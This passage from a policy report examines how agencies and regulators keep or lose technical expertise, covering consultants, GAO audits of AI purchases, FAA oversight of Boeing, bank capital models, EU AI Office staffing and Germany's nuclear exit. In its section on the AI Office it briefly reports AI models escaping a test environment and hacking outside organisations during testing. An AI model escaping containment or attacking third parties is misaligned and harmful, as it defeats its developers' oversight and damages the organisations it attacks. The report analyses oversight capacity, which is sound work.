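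Britain tried an in-house alternative to consultants, the Government Consulting Hub, which opened in May 2021 with 70 to 100 staff. They advised departments and ran a platform for sharing what departments had learned from consultants. The Cabinet Office closed the hub in January 2023. The auditors attributed the closure to a drive to reduce civil service numbers, while The Irish Times reported that the hub had struggled to match the range of outside firms, and both explanations may be true. Australia has gone further, with a 2023 framework listing core work that only public servants may do. A year later its public service had 18,747 more permanent staff and 2,285 fewer temporary ones. A government can therefore rebuild its permanent staff, but these figures don't measure how well the new staff can judge a supplier's work.

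### Congress without its technology office

The US Congress lost technical staff when it closed its Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). It had created the office in 1972 because members felt outmatched by the experts in executive agencies. One senator had complained in 1963 that committees too often took their expert advice from the scientists who would spend the money. Over more than two decades, OTA produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*. In its last year it had a budget of $22 million and around 200 staff, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Fact Sheet*.

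OTA did not need to operate a technology to assess it. It reported on the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against ballistic missiles, though nobody had built one. That report caused OTA's best-known controversy. The Heritage Foundation, a think tank, accused OTA of political bias, and experts from the programme's own office and from Los Alamos National Laboratory questioned the report's accuracy. Three reviewers chosen by OTA's director commended it. OTA relied heavily on contractors and outside panels, but it had its own staff to define the questions and put the answers together. The benefits office in the earlier example no longer had such staff.

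Congress stopped funding OTA in 1995, when a new Republican majority was cutting the legislature's spending. Critics called the office slow and biased, and said it duplicated the work of other bodies. The House Appropriations Committee expected the Congressional Research Service, the General Accounting Office (GAO, the federal auditor now called the Government Accountability Office) and the National Academies to do any work that was still necessary. Senator Daniel Inouye objected that GAO's staff were auditors and accountants, not scientists.

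GAO began doing technology assessments in 2002 and had completed 16 by 2019. That year it set up a dedicated science and technology office with 49 analysts and plans for 140. OTA's total of 750 includes memoranda and workshop proceedings, so comparing it with GAO's 16 assessments would exaggerate the decline. According to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Congress Needs the Office of Technology Assessment*, GAO produced 157 science and technology reports of all kinds over 16 years. Physics Today's *The dream of a more science-savvy Congress refuses to die* reports that the National Academy of Public Administration, which studied the matter for Congress, found differing opinions on whether GAO's work was as good as OTA's.

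Twenty-four years passed between OTA's closure and the new office. This gap had a different cause from the lockout that Cohen and Levinthal describe, though it looks similar. Members of Congress knew what they had lost, and several tried to bring OTA back. In 2019 the House voted $6 million for it, but the final budget included no money for it. An institution that refuses AI could likewise take decades to rebuild its expertise, even though it could afford to do so sooner, because nobody who controls the budget thinks the expertise is worth paying for.

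### The federal technologists who left in 2025

On 1 March 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing and property for federal agencies, eliminated 18F, a team of about 90 people who helped other agencies with their technology. The team had worked on some 450 projects in its first ten years. The email to staff called 18F "non-critical" and cited an instruction to cut "non-essential consulting" (Nextgov/FCW, *GSA eliminates 18F*, 2025). At about that time GSA calculated that the ten best-paid outside consultancies were due to receive $65 billion in federal fees in 2025 and later years (FedScoop, *General Services Administration eliminated the 18F program*). In May, 80 former employees appealed against their removal, arguing that the administration had ignored the legal requirements for layoffs (Heckman, *GSA shutting down 18F was ‘retaliation’ by DOGE*, 2025).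 The US Digital Service, a similar team in the White House, became the Department of Government Efficiency, and many of its earlier staff resigned or lost their jobs.

These teams were a small part of a larger loss. Between 20 January and the end of 2025, 19,519 people in technology, data and telecommunications jobs left the federal government, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Agencies lost around 20,000 tech workers last year* (2026). Only about 450 were laid off. Many others retired, resigned or accepted deferred resignation offers, though former employees often dispute that they left voluntarily. The net loss was 17,228, so new hires replaced only about 12 per cent of those who left. Across all occupations at 22 large agencies, hires equalled about a third of departures, according to GAO's figures for the year, which include temporary staff.

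Nextgov/FCW linked the departures to a stalled overhaul of a system for tracking diseases such as tuberculosis and to slower modernisation of tax systems. The government's chief information officer, Greg Barbaccia, acknowledged "quite a bit of disruption" but said there had been no major system failures across the board. Both were talking about whether systems run, but an agency can keep its systems running for years with too few people to judge a new one, so outages would not reveal that decline.

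The government has since started to rebuild. In December 2025 it launched Tech Force, which recruits mostly early-career technologists for two years at a time and aims for 1,000 people in its first cohort. About 500 had started work by mid-November 2026, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). That is fast by federal standards, since an earlier drive to recruit AI specialists brought in around 250 people in a year, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force*. But 500 recruits equal only about 3 per cent of the previous year's net loss. Those who leave after two years will also take much of what they have learned about their agencies with them.

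Federal agencies lost more than 17,000 technologists in 2025 without refusing AI. Their reported use of it grew sharply that year. The acting head of GSA was keen to use AI to cut staff, so the wider use and the lost expertise may partly have come from the same policy. The losses left agencies with fewer people of their own to learn from the extra use.

### What agencies learned from buying AI

The best evidence on AI itself comes from GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). The auditors examined 13 purchases: four at the Department of Defense, four at Homeland Security, three at Veterans Affairs and two at GSA. They read 44 contracts and other agreements from September 2018 to February 2025 and interviewed the officials in charge. They chose the purchases for variety, so the findings may not hold for federal agencies in general.

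Officials described six kinds of difficulty:

- finding technical experts
- securing rights over data and intellectual property
- the slowness of federal contracting
- defining what the agency needed
- testing systems before and after purchase
- predicting the cost

All five agencies interviewed, including the Department of Commerce, confirmed all six problems. The agreement was unanimous partly because the auditors kept the problems that most of the agencies had raised and then checked them with the others.

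The shortage of experts made it harder for agencies to choose suppliers. Officials buying a system to help assess veterans' benefit claims struggled to set good criteria for comparing bids because they had too little technical expertise. Agencies also acquired some AI without comparing bids for it. For example, GSA bought software for tracking building maintenance, and the vendor added a chatbot that GSA had not asked for.

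Two purchases at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) show how contract terms can limit what an agency learns. One system used aerial images to find buildings that a disaster had damaged. FEMA had not obtained certain data rights when it awarded the contract, so it could not share the system's output with other federal agencies or the states. The other system helped communities draft plans for reducing the damage from future disasters. FEMA bought it through an existing contract to meet its deadlines. That contract restricted the terms FEMA could add, and FEMA could not require the vendor to test the system after the award. Homeland Security told the auditors in February 2026 that FEMA no longer used either system.

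By using the damage system, FEMA's staff found that it had trouble telling different types of dwelling apart. They also expected it to be less accurate in regions unlike those in its training images. Use should provide this kind of knowledge, but the staff told the vendor and did not write it down, so colleagues elsewhere who used the same contract might never have heard of it.

The same thing happened at Veterans Affairs after a better decision. The department tried a system that searched veterans' survey responses for signs of suicidal thoughts, concluded that it did not improve on existing tools enough to justify the cost, and retired it in January 2023, before it was fully operational. Its staff had judged the system properly without deploying it widely, but they kept no record of the lessons, even though the department was buying other AI for suicide prevention.

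None of the four agencies whose purchases GAO examined required staff to collect lessons from AI purchases. White House guidance from April 2025 directs agencies to share these lessons through a common repository, but officials said they were not ready to, because their own policies did not require them to gather the lessons. Officials at all four agencies told GAO they had to work out on their own how to buy AI. The agencies accepted GAO's recommendation to change their policies.

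Maven, a military programme that analyses images to identify potential targets, is the review's strongest evidence that institutions learn by using AI. To get it quickly, the Pentagon first funded it without well-defined requirements, and officials then found that they could not hold vendors to their weekly deliverables. They wrote more precise requirements into later contracts and awarded small ones to several vendors to test their products before buying more. They also brought together computer scientists, engineers and testing specialists to advise on decisions. Practice made these officials better buyers, but they had technical staff to draw on and a series of contracts in which to correct their mistakes, and they still said they needed more training on intellectual property.

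### Use, skill and cause

Most of the agencies in these cases used a great deal of technology, but several had too little expertise to judge what they were buying. Using a technology through contractors was therefore not enough to preserve knowledge of it. Most of the contracts GAO examined were for services, which may explain why. Under such a contract, the vendor supplies the AI's output on a continuing basis and does much of the work an agency might have learned from.

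It is harder to say how much knowledge an institution loses by outsourcing. Few studies compare similar institutions that differ mainly in who does their technical work, and few measure skill directly. Auditors have counted staff, contracts and spending, or asked officials for their opinions. A lack of skill may also lead to outsourcing, as British departments often hired consultants because they already lacked skilled people. It would help here too to give the same system with planted faults to teams from two similar agencies, one with in-house technical staff and one without.

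These cases are also only indirect evidence about refusal, because none of the institutions had refused the technology in question. A refusal could even slow hollowing-out, if the institution spent on its own engineers what it would have paid an AI supplier. But it seems at least as likely to speed it up, because managers without AI projects may see little reason to keep people who understand AI, and a budget office looking for savings could call those staff non-critical, as GSA did with 18F. The effect of a refusal on technical staff will depend largely on whether the institution has given them other work.

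### Specifications, tests and data

An assessor can begin by finding out who wrote the institution's last few specifications for complex software. If an employee drafted them and can explain why each requirement is there, the institution probably has some of the skill it would need to buy or judge AI. If a consultant wrote them, the assessor should ask whether the institution has hired outside help for the same task before, and whether any employee could do it next time. Refusing AI also requires a kind of specification, because someone has to decide which products count as AI. For example, whoever drew up the list of banned programs for New York's schools should be able to defend what it includes and leaves out.

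The assessor should ask similar questions about testing, including who chose the test cases and whether the supplier could see them in advance. The White House guidance advises agencies to test with data that the vendor cannot access and that closely resemble the data in real use. The assessor should also find out whether staff can repeat a test after an update without the supplier's help, and whether anyone else could run it if the person in charge left. An institution that has refused AI may have no AI tests, but its tests of other software will show who does this work.

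The questions about data matter even to an institution that never intends to deploy AI. To test an AI system on its past cases, the institution needs the records, the known outcomes and the right to use them for testing. If a contractor runs its existing software, the contractor may hold the records, and the contract may limit how the institution uses them or whom it shows them to. The institution would then need the contractor's permission to run the test.

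## Measure how far the overseer depends on the overseen

An agency that needs its contractor's permission to run a test depends on the organisation it is supposed to check. Regulators are often in a similar position, because few of them operate what they regulate. Aviation authorities don't build airliners, and bank supervisors don't lend to homebuyers. They learn much of what they know from the companies they oversee, and would no matter how much technology they used themselves. An assessor who finds a regulator relying on AI companies therefore has to work out whether the reliance is dangerous and whether refusing to use AI added to it.

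Dependence is well documented in aircraft certification, bank capital rules and the European Union's AI law. None of the regulators involved had refused the technology, so these cases are most useful for recognising causes of dependence other than refusal.

### How Boeing's employees certified Boeing's aircraft

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve an airliner's design before airlines can fly it. It has too few engineers to check everything, and for more than 50 years it has used delegated certification, in which a regulator lets employees of the regulated company do checks for it. Much of what is known about how this worked at Boeing comes from *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote after an 18-month investigation.

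In 2005 the FAA expanded delegation by letting companies such as Boeing set up units of their own employees to decide whether a component or system meets the FAA's requirements. These employees, called "authorised representatives", act for the FAA when they make these decisions. The FAA meant to leave them the well-understood, low-risk designs and keep the novel or safety-critical ones for its own engineers. In many instances, company representatives came to perform more than 90 per cent of certification activities. That share could be reasonable, since much of an airliner's design is routine, but only if FAA engineers can recognise the parts that are not routine.

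One such part of the 737 MAX was MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft carried two. In October 2018 a faulty reading triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The software pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots fought it, and the aircraft crashed. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in March 2019 after a similar failure. The two crashes killed all 346 people on board.

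Boeing first presented MCAS as a system for unusual high-speed manoeuvres, but in 2016 it extended MCAS to low speeds and let it move the tail surface much further. The Department of Transportation's inspector general later found that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change but key certification engineers did not. Good Morning America reported the House committee's preliminary findings that Boeing failed to classify MCAS as safety-critical, and that it played down the software's novelty to avoid closer FAA scrutiny and extra pilot training.

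The FAA also lacked important evidence about how quickly pilots would react to an MCAS error. Boeing assumed about four seconds, but its own test pilots took more than ten in simulators, according to AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters*. Boeing did not tell the FAA about this result, because no rule required it to. FAA engineers with more experience of similar software might have asked better questions, but they could not have learned of the result from experience alone. Building the aircraft did not guarantee understanding either. The House committee found that the chief project engineer for the 737 MAX had approved MCAS without fully understanding it.

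### Pressure, silence and the 2020 reform

Some of Boeing's representatives had noticed problems and raised them inside the company but did not report them to the FAA. In an internal survey in November 2016, 39 per cent of the representatives said they had experienced "undue pressure". The FAA relied on Boeing's experts but had no reliable way of learning what they thought.

The House committee found that senior FAA managers had sided with Boeing against the agency's own specialists over rudder cables on the 737 MAX and lightning protection on the 787. In a draft survey of FAA safety staff from February 2020, 56 per cent of those in aircraft certification said that outside influence on the agency was affecting safety. In the two disputes, the specialists understood the hazards, so more practice with the technology would have changed little. This fits the objection from Vaintrob's readers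 that regulators lack willingness more than competence.

The inquiries disagreed about how much the certification route mattered. Boeing had certified the MAX as a variation on a design from 1967, which spared it from many newer safety rules. A special committee set up by the Transportation Secretary asked a wide range of experts whether certifying it as a new aircraft would have brought closer scrutiny or a safer aircraft, and reported that all of them said no. A Boeing engineer who had worked on the MAX called this conclusion "utterly incorrect". A technical review for the FAA warned that examining only the changed parts of an aircraft can miss how those changes affect the whole system, including the crew. When a supplier presents a new AI model as an update, overseers also have to choose between examining only the changes and examining the whole system.

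In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to give the FAA safety-critical information about systems that can move the flight controls without the pilot's input. The FAA must check the assumptions about human reactions that underlie a critical design feature before it delegates the approval. It also approves the individual employees who represent it at large manufacturers, assigns its own advisers to them, and can fine a company whose managers interfere with their work. These changes deal with disclosure, incentives and the choice of what to delegate, and none requires FAA staff to build or fly more aircraft.

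The FAA still delegates work to Boeing. In May 2025 it renewed Boeing's authorisation for three years. That September it let Boeing resume issuing some of the certificates that clear individual 737 MAX and 787 aircraft for delivery. The FAA had taken over that job in 2019 for the MAX and in 2022 for the 787. Boeing and the FAA were to issue the certificates in alternating weeks, which allows a useful comparison because aircraft from the same production line go to different inspectors. If Boeing's inspectors kept finding fewer faults than the FAA's, the difference would need an explanation.

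The FAA depended on Boeing partly because the law allowed delegation, the agency had limited staff, and Congress had encouraged it to delegate more, most recently in a law passed a few weeks before the Lion Air crash. Boeing's secrecy and the FAA managers' deference explain much of the rest. A refusal to use technology played no part in this dependence.

### Bank supervisors and the banks' own models

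A bank supervisor has to decide whether a bank holds enough capital, meaning shareholders' money that can absorb losses. Under the Basel II rules, which an international committee of supervisors agreed in 2004, large banks could use their own statistical models to help set the requirement. They estimated how likely each type of borrower was to default within a year and, in the advanced version, how much of the loan they would then lose. A formula turned these estimates into an amount of capital. For mortgages, leaving out minor adjustments, it was:

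K = L × [N((G(p) + √R × G(0.999)) / √(1 − R)) − p]

K is the capital required as a share of the loan, p is the probability of default, and L is the share of the loan lost in a default. R measures how much borrowers tend to get into financial trouble at the same time, and the rules set it at 0.15 for mortgages. N gives the proportion of a standard bell curve below a given value, and G is the inverse of N. The formula estimates the losses in a year so bad that only one in a thousand would be worse, then subtracts the losses expected in an average year.

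Suppose a bank has £100 million of mortgages and expects to lose 45 per cent of any loan that defaults. It needs about £4.5 million of capital if it puts the probability of default at 1 per cent, but about £2.8 million, or 38 per cent less, if it puts the probability at 0.5 per cent. A bank can earn a higher return for its shareholders when it needs less capital, so it has a reason to prefer the lower estimate, and the supervisor has to judge which estimate is right.

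Large companies seldom default, so the data often could not settle the matter for them. Take a bank that has lent to 200 such companies for five years. If each has a 0.1 per cent chance of defaulting in a year, the bank should expect one default. If the true chance is twice as high, it should expect two. If defaults are independent, the bank would see none 37 per cent of the time in the safer case and 14 per cent in the riskier one. A supervisor could therefore learn very little from a clean record. Basel II accepted five years of default data, and for many banks the years before the 2008 financial crisis were unusually good.

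Supervisors also relied on the banks' own use of the models. Basel II required a bank to use its estimates in lending decisions, on the theory that it would be careful with numbers that affected its own business. This "use test" was a sensible safeguard against models built only to please the supervisor, but it could miss a model that ranked borrowers well while understating the risk of every one of them. Ranking is most of what a lending officer needs, so a bank could use such a model for years without discovering the error.

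In a study published in 2013, the Basel Committee exposed some of these errors without building a better model. It asked 32 large banks to estimate the risk of the same borrowers. Their estimates differed enough to move a bank's capital ratio up to two percentage points above or below a benchmark of 10 per cent, although most banks were within one point. The comparison could not establish which bank was right, but supervisors could use it to decide where to ask questions.

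Sometimes supervisors had the information but didn't ask about it. In January 2012 JPMorgan Chase reported to its main US supervisor that a new model would cut the measured risk of one of its investment offices by nearly half. A Senate investigation later found that the supervisor raised no concerns at the time. The office lost more than $6 billion that year. A sudden fall in measured risk calls for an explanation, and a supervisor can ask for one without being able to run the model.

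Later rules relied less on supervisors' judgement. In 2017 the Basel Committee set a floor on the risk-weighted assets that banks calculate with their own models. This total, which determines a bank's capital requirement, cannot fall below 72.5 per cent of what the standard method gives. The committee also stopped banks from estimating their own loss rates on loans to large companies and other banks, and set minimum values for other estimates. Countries have phased in these rules at different speeds. The floor protects a supervisor that cannot tell a good model from a bad one, but it also reduces banks' incentive to improve their models.

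Other supervisors built their own expertise. The European Central Bank spent several years inspecting models at 65 banks, with some help from outside consultants. By 2021 it had found more than 5,000 shortcomings, and its corrections had added about €275 billion to the banks' risk-weighted assets. The US Federal Reserve developed its own models for annual stress tests, using detailed loan data that banks have to supply. It learned to estimate loan losses independently without running a commercial lending business.

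Supervisors depended on banks because the rules made the bank's estimate the starting point, data on rare defaults were scarce, and supervisors had too few specialists to examine so many models. Refusal cannot explain this dependence, because they had not refused to use statistical models.

### The EU's AI Office and its powers

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has had the legal power to demand information from the makers of general-purpose AI models, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and order a company to reduce a risk. It can also have a model restricted or withdrawn from the EU market. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

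The Office would rather not start with these powers. In its guidance for companies, the European Commission (2026) calls "technical compliance dialogues" the Office's first tool of choice and says the Office will continue them and may step them up. Talking to a company's engineers is an efficient way to learn about its models, but an official who relies mainly on these conversations needs to know enough to notice what the engineers leave out.

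The EU's AI Act also relies heavily on companies to assess themselves. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt explain in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that most AI systems need no official approval before they go on sale. The company usually decides whether a system counts as high-risk, and then whether it meets the rules. Classifying a system can be hard even for a company acting in good faith. In one study they cite, experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40 per cent of 106 uses of AI. The code of practice for general-purpose models also lets companies choose the tests and safeguards they consider appropriate, provided they justify their choices. Engin and colleagues criticise risk-based laws such as the AI Act for matching obligations to potential harm without a theory of whether regulators can act on those obligations.

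### Who works at the AI Office

The Office had 125 staff in late 2025, including lawyers, economists, policy analysts and technical specialists, against a goal of 140, according to Gardhouse and colleagues. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* that the Office planned to hire another 53. Before the new powers took effect, the commissioner responsible, Henna Virkkunen, told a member of the European Parliament that the Office had more than 140 staff. Over 40 worked in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds (her reply is in Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*).

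Later figures are hard to reconcile. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the evaluation unit at 36 people in late July. Three days later, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (McNeil, 2026) reported that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. If the earlier total of 140 did not already include them, the Office would have about 180. But the safety unit still had only about 40 people in late September, according to New York Times reporting summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). The new staff may have joined other units or not yet started work.

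The experts who led the drafting of the code of practice wanted 100 people in the safety unit and 200 working on the Act as a whole. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation by the organisation Pour Demain that at least 160 staff supervise general-purpose models by 2030. These numbers are informed opinions, since nobody has measured how many people the job takes. METR, a nonprofit that mainly tests what AI agents can do and what risks they pose, had about 30 staff when Gardhouse and colleagues wrote. The AI Office's safety unit is only slightly larger and has to cover many more kinds of risk.

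Pay is one obstacle to hiring. Gardhouse and colleagues compared basic salaries for technical jobs, converted into US dollars:

| Employer | Basic salary for technical jobs |
|---|---|
| EU AI Office | $52,000–109,000 |
| UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI | $126,000–175,000 |
| METR | $200,000–340,000 |
| Leading AI companies, European offices | $241,000–422,000 |

The figures are for senior jobs, except at METR, where they cover technical roles such as research engineer. A public body will rarely match what AI companies pay, but the British institute's salaries suggest that a government can offer much more than the AI Office does. At least two of the Office's staff moved to the institute in 2025, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The institute began with £100 million in funding, more than twice the AI Office's €46.5 million.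 The AI Office also has to follow the Commission's slow hiring procedures and consider the balance of nationalities among its staff.

A well-staffed evaluation team would still need powerful computers. Gardhouse and colleagues found no clear plan for how the Office would obtain them. They point out that renting them from a commercial cloud provider could create security risks when the tests involve sensitive data. If the Office had to run its tests on the developer's machines, it would depend on the developer again.

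### National authorities and the first enforcement test

National authorities enforce most of the rules on other AI systems. Member states were supposed to name these authorities by August 2025, but several missed the deadline, including France. As of April 2026, the French parliament still had not approved the bill that would name all of the country's authorities, according to Glacis (2026), a company that sells compliance services. In a letter from civil society groups, epicenter.works warned that missing national laws and poorly funded authorities would leave gaps in enforcement. When enforcement began, the European Commission still had to remind governments to name and adequately fund their authorities (*Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). In Germany, a draft law proposed 100 posts for the national body.

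An authority cannot oversee anything until it legally exists, however much its future staff know about AI. The delays are failures of legislation and budgeting.

The AI Office's first serious test began in July 2026, before its powers took effect, when OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic, another AI developer, then disclosed that its models had hacked three other organisations during testing. By October the Commission was looking into both companies, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. Uuk explains that the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies, and formal investigations could open that month (Stanciuc,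 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

These investigations should be a better measure of the Office's independence than its staff numbers. The Office can check what the companies wrote if it reconstructs the incidents from raw logs, or gets access to the models and reproduces their behaviour. If it can only send further questions, it depends on the companies' accounts. A decision that the Act does not apply would reflect a limit of the law and would be little evidence of the Office's technical skill or lack of it.

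The Commission uses AI and gives its staff a general-purpose AI tool called GPT@EC. That tool may help them draft documents, but the AI Office has still had to recruit people who can test frontier models. Pay, hiring rules, late legislation and the exemption for testing explain the Office's difficulties better than any lack of everyday AI use. Politics has also contributed, as fears about European competitiveness slowed the Act's implementation, according to reporting that Uuk summarises.

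### When borrowed expertise works

It is often sensible for a regulator to depend on a company for information, because the company's engineers know the product better than any outsider. A regulator that insisted on repeating all their work would be slow and might learn less. Aviation authorities around the world delegate for this reason. The House committee itself acknowledged that aviation safety had advanced significantly in the two decades before the crashes, when the FAA was delegating heavily. Better engines, training and air traffic control may explain those advances, but the record is hard to reconcile with the idea that delegation always ruins oversight.

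Delegation works only if the regulator keeps enough knowledge to decide for itself what to check and to recognise a poor answer. The European Central Bank could use consultants in its inspections because its own supervisors decided which findings mattered and what the banks had to correct. The AI Office also uses outside experts. Its Scientific Panel has 60 independent members, serving two-year terms, in fields such as frontier AI and technical auditing, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The panel can formally alert the Office to risks. This makes the Office less dependent on the companies it oversees, provided panel members have no stake in the companies they discuss, but the Office's own staff still have to turn an alert into a case.

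A regulator can carry out a check itself and still miss a problem. In 2013 a battery caught fire on a Boeing 787 that had landed in Boston. US accident investigators concluded that Boeing's safety assessment had not considered the worst effects of such a fire, and that the FAA had missed this when it reviewed the assessment. Anyone assessing a regulator should therefore look at what its reviews have found, as well as how many it has carried out.

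### How to measure dependence

An assessor can start with the share of checks that the overseer runs independently, but should calculate it separately for checks that are critical to safety. Suppose a product needs 100 checks, ten of them critical, and the regulator runs ten itself. It would report delegating 90 per cent of the work whether it ran the ten critical checks or ten routine ones, but in the second case it would depend on the company for every critical check. A check should count as independent only if the overseer chose the cases and its own staff, or an outside body with no stake in the result, ran it.

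Few overseers can repeat every important test, but they can repeat a sample. An assessor could pick five of a company's results at random, ask the overseer's staff to reproduce them, and record how long the staff take and whether they need the company's computers or help. Where several companies make similar products, the overseer can copy the Basel Committee and give them all the same cases to assess. Wide disagreement among the companies' answers would show the overseer where to look, even if it could not produce a better answer itself.

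The 737 MAX case suggests a way to test how information reaches the overseer. The assessor chooses a few important changes to products already under review and finds out when the overseer's engineers learned of each one, and from whom. The assessor also counts how many failures the overseer discovered itself and how many it heard about from the company, the press or the public. New York's schools, which had to ask vendors about new AI features, would do badly on this test.

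Records of disagreement help an assessor tell whether an overseer lacks knowledge or will. If the overseer's staff have never challenged a company's evidence, they may not understand it. If they often object but managers overrule them without giving technical reasons, technical training will not solve the problem. The assessor should read some of the disputes, because counting objections alone would encourage staff to raise trivial ones.

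Staffing figures can give an early warning. They should cover how many staff can run a critical test, how long technical posts stay vacant, how pay compares with that of similar public bodies, and where staff go when they leave.

An institution considering a refusal should take these measurements before it decides and repeat them every year. Suppose it refuses, and its independent share of critical tests falls from 40 per cent to 10. If its testers left because a nearby public body paid twice as much, the refusal probably contributed little to the fall. If pay and budgets stayed the same and the testers left because they had no AI to work on, the refusal is a much more likely cause. Comparison with a similar institution that kept using AI over the same period would strengthen the evidence, especially if that institution's share held steady.

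## Compare with institutions that gave up a technology they still had to oversee

A few governments have deliberately given up a technology they still had to oversee. Germany and Italy closed their nuclear power stations but still had to supervise the dismantling, manage the waste and judge the risks from reactors across the border. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969 but still had to defend itself against those of other countries. These governments refused a technology, so their cases test the claim better than those of Boeing's regulator or the banks' supervisors. The tests are still imperfect, because each government had used the technology for decades before giving it up.

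### Germany's remaining work

Germany shut its last nuclear power stations on 15 April 2023, more than 60 years after an experimental reactor at Kahl first fed the grid. *The shutdown of the last NPPs in Germany* gives this history and was published by GRS, the nonprofit company that advises the federal government on reactor safety. The exit covers only commercial electricity, so research reactors and plants that make nuclear fuel may carry on, with no legal end date. In its 2020 analysis of the skills it would need, *Bedarfsanalyse für die Sicherheit kerntechnischer Einrichtungen*, the environment ministry (BMU) expected dismantling to last until about 2045.

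Reactors abroad are harder for Germany to oversee because it has no power to license or close them. It can only argue, help write international rules and prepare for emergencies. France plans eight new reactors and Poland is preparing to build its first, and an accident in either country could affect Germany. The parties that formed the government in 2018 wanted to keep influencing reactor safety in Europe after the nuclear exit, and accepted that Germany would need the expertise to be taken seriously. Their agreement led to the competence strategy that the cabinet adopted in August 2020 (Bundesregierung, 2020).

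### Staff, students and professors

Germany's main federal directorate for nuclear safety has around 40 staff working on the country's duties under the international safety convention, about 25 of them with a scientific or technical background. About 35 more people work on these duties at the federal office for nuclear waste. The environment ministry (BMUKN) gave these figures in Germany's report for an international review in April 2026. They don't show how much oversight capacity Germany lost by giving up nuclear power, because a country with fewer reactors needs fewer people to supervise them.

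Many experienced officials have retired or soon will, and the authorities can often fill a vacancy only with someone who has no relevant nuclear knowledge. BMUKN assumes that a new recruit needs three years to be fully trained. The ministry had the same trouble recruiting when reactors were still running, and in 2020 it said the problem was not new. The one change it expected was that newcomers would no longer be able to gain experience on the job in every area of nuclear technology. That loss of experience is the first step in the claim that giving up a technology erodes an institution's capacity to oversee it.

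Evidence about students is thin. In atw (2023), a nuclear industry magazine, Jörg Starflinger, who runs the nuclear energy institute at the University of Stuttgart, complained of a shortage of specialists. The magazine reported that student numbers there had clearly fallen across engineering as a whole, so the nuclear exit can hardly be the main cause. Some research posts have survived or been added. The German Chemical Society, in GDCh (2026), worries about the state of nuclear chemistry in 20 years, but lists a refilled professorship in Berlin, joint appointments with universities in Leipzig and Cottbus, and a new chair in Karlsruhe. The federal government in effect pays for several of these posts, although universities are the responsibility of the states.

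The loss of specialists also began long before the exit. Most of Germany's reactors started up in the 1970s and 1980s, and companies had hired quickly to design and build them. Staff numbers then fell, especially among manufacturers, and the industry needed almost no new recruits, according to a document from StMUV, Bavaria's environment ministry. Nuclear power still supplied 30 per cent of the country's electricity when the ministry published it. A country that had kept its reactors but stopped building new ones would have lost many of these people too.

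The timing doesn't show how much of the later decline was due to the exit. Germany first passed a law to exit nuclear power in 2002, and returned to the policy in 2011 after the Fukushima accident. Students choosing a career in 2012 knew that the power stations would close. An announced refusal can drive people away years before it takes effect, so the exit could have contributed to a decline even before 2023.

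### What Germany did to keep its knowledge

Until the middle of 2024, federal officials practised on a power-station simulator and a glass model of a reactor at a training company. By October 2025 the German Nuclear Society (KTG) was advertising, in *Not just for emergencies*, a talk by a trainer from the "former" simulator centre in Essen. The ministry had foreseen in 2020 that outside courses would disappear. It suggested that GRS take over more of the teaching, that staff take courses at research reactors, and that some spend time with foreign regulators to gain experience of supervising a working power station. The last suggestion depends on other countries still running nuclear power stations.

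The government's strategy covers six areas, from university teaching and research to international work and careers. Ministries fund doctoral posts and junior research groups, and in 2023 they set up two networks to coordinate training, one for nuclear safety and one for radiation protection. An online portal gives officials and their advisers access to more than 130,000 documents. Since December 2020, the law has required that nuclear authorities have enough staff and money for their duties.

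The cost of the strategy is hard to estimate because the ministries pay for it out of their own budgets. The nearest figure is about €65 million a year, which the environment ministry can spend on safety research, related studies and international projects, according to Bundesregierung (2025), the German original of the 2026 review report. This leaves out the research ministry's funding for the large national laboratories, so it isn't the full cost of keeping nuclear competence. It also includes radiation protection, which Germany would need for its hospitals anyway, so it isn't simply an extra cost created by the exit.

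People outside government hold much of the practical knowledge. State authorities, which do most of the supervising, rely on technical inspection companies known as TÜVs. Long-term contracts oblige these companies to keep qualified staff, and their experts check an operator's safety calculations with different methods and software where they can. Officials mainly need broad knowledge, enough to see whether an expert's report has missed something. TÜVs and the reactor manufacturer Framatome now do more work for customers abroad from offices in Germany, which keeps German engineers in practice. The government's knowledge therefore depends partly on those foreign customers, and on officials still knowing enough to question what the experts tell them.

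### How well it has worked

The most independent assessment comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In 2019, while reactors were still running, its reviewers found that key parts of the federal authorities had few qualified engineers. When they returned in October 2023, six months after the shutdown, Germany had dealt with all six of their recommendations and 23 of their 25 suggestions, according to the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Follow-up Mission* (2023). The reviewers counted the competence strategy as progress but called finding enough experienced engineers "a continuous challenge". Another IAEA team reviewing radioactive waste management also found that Germany had addressed most of the earlier advice, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA sees continued German commitment to waste management*.

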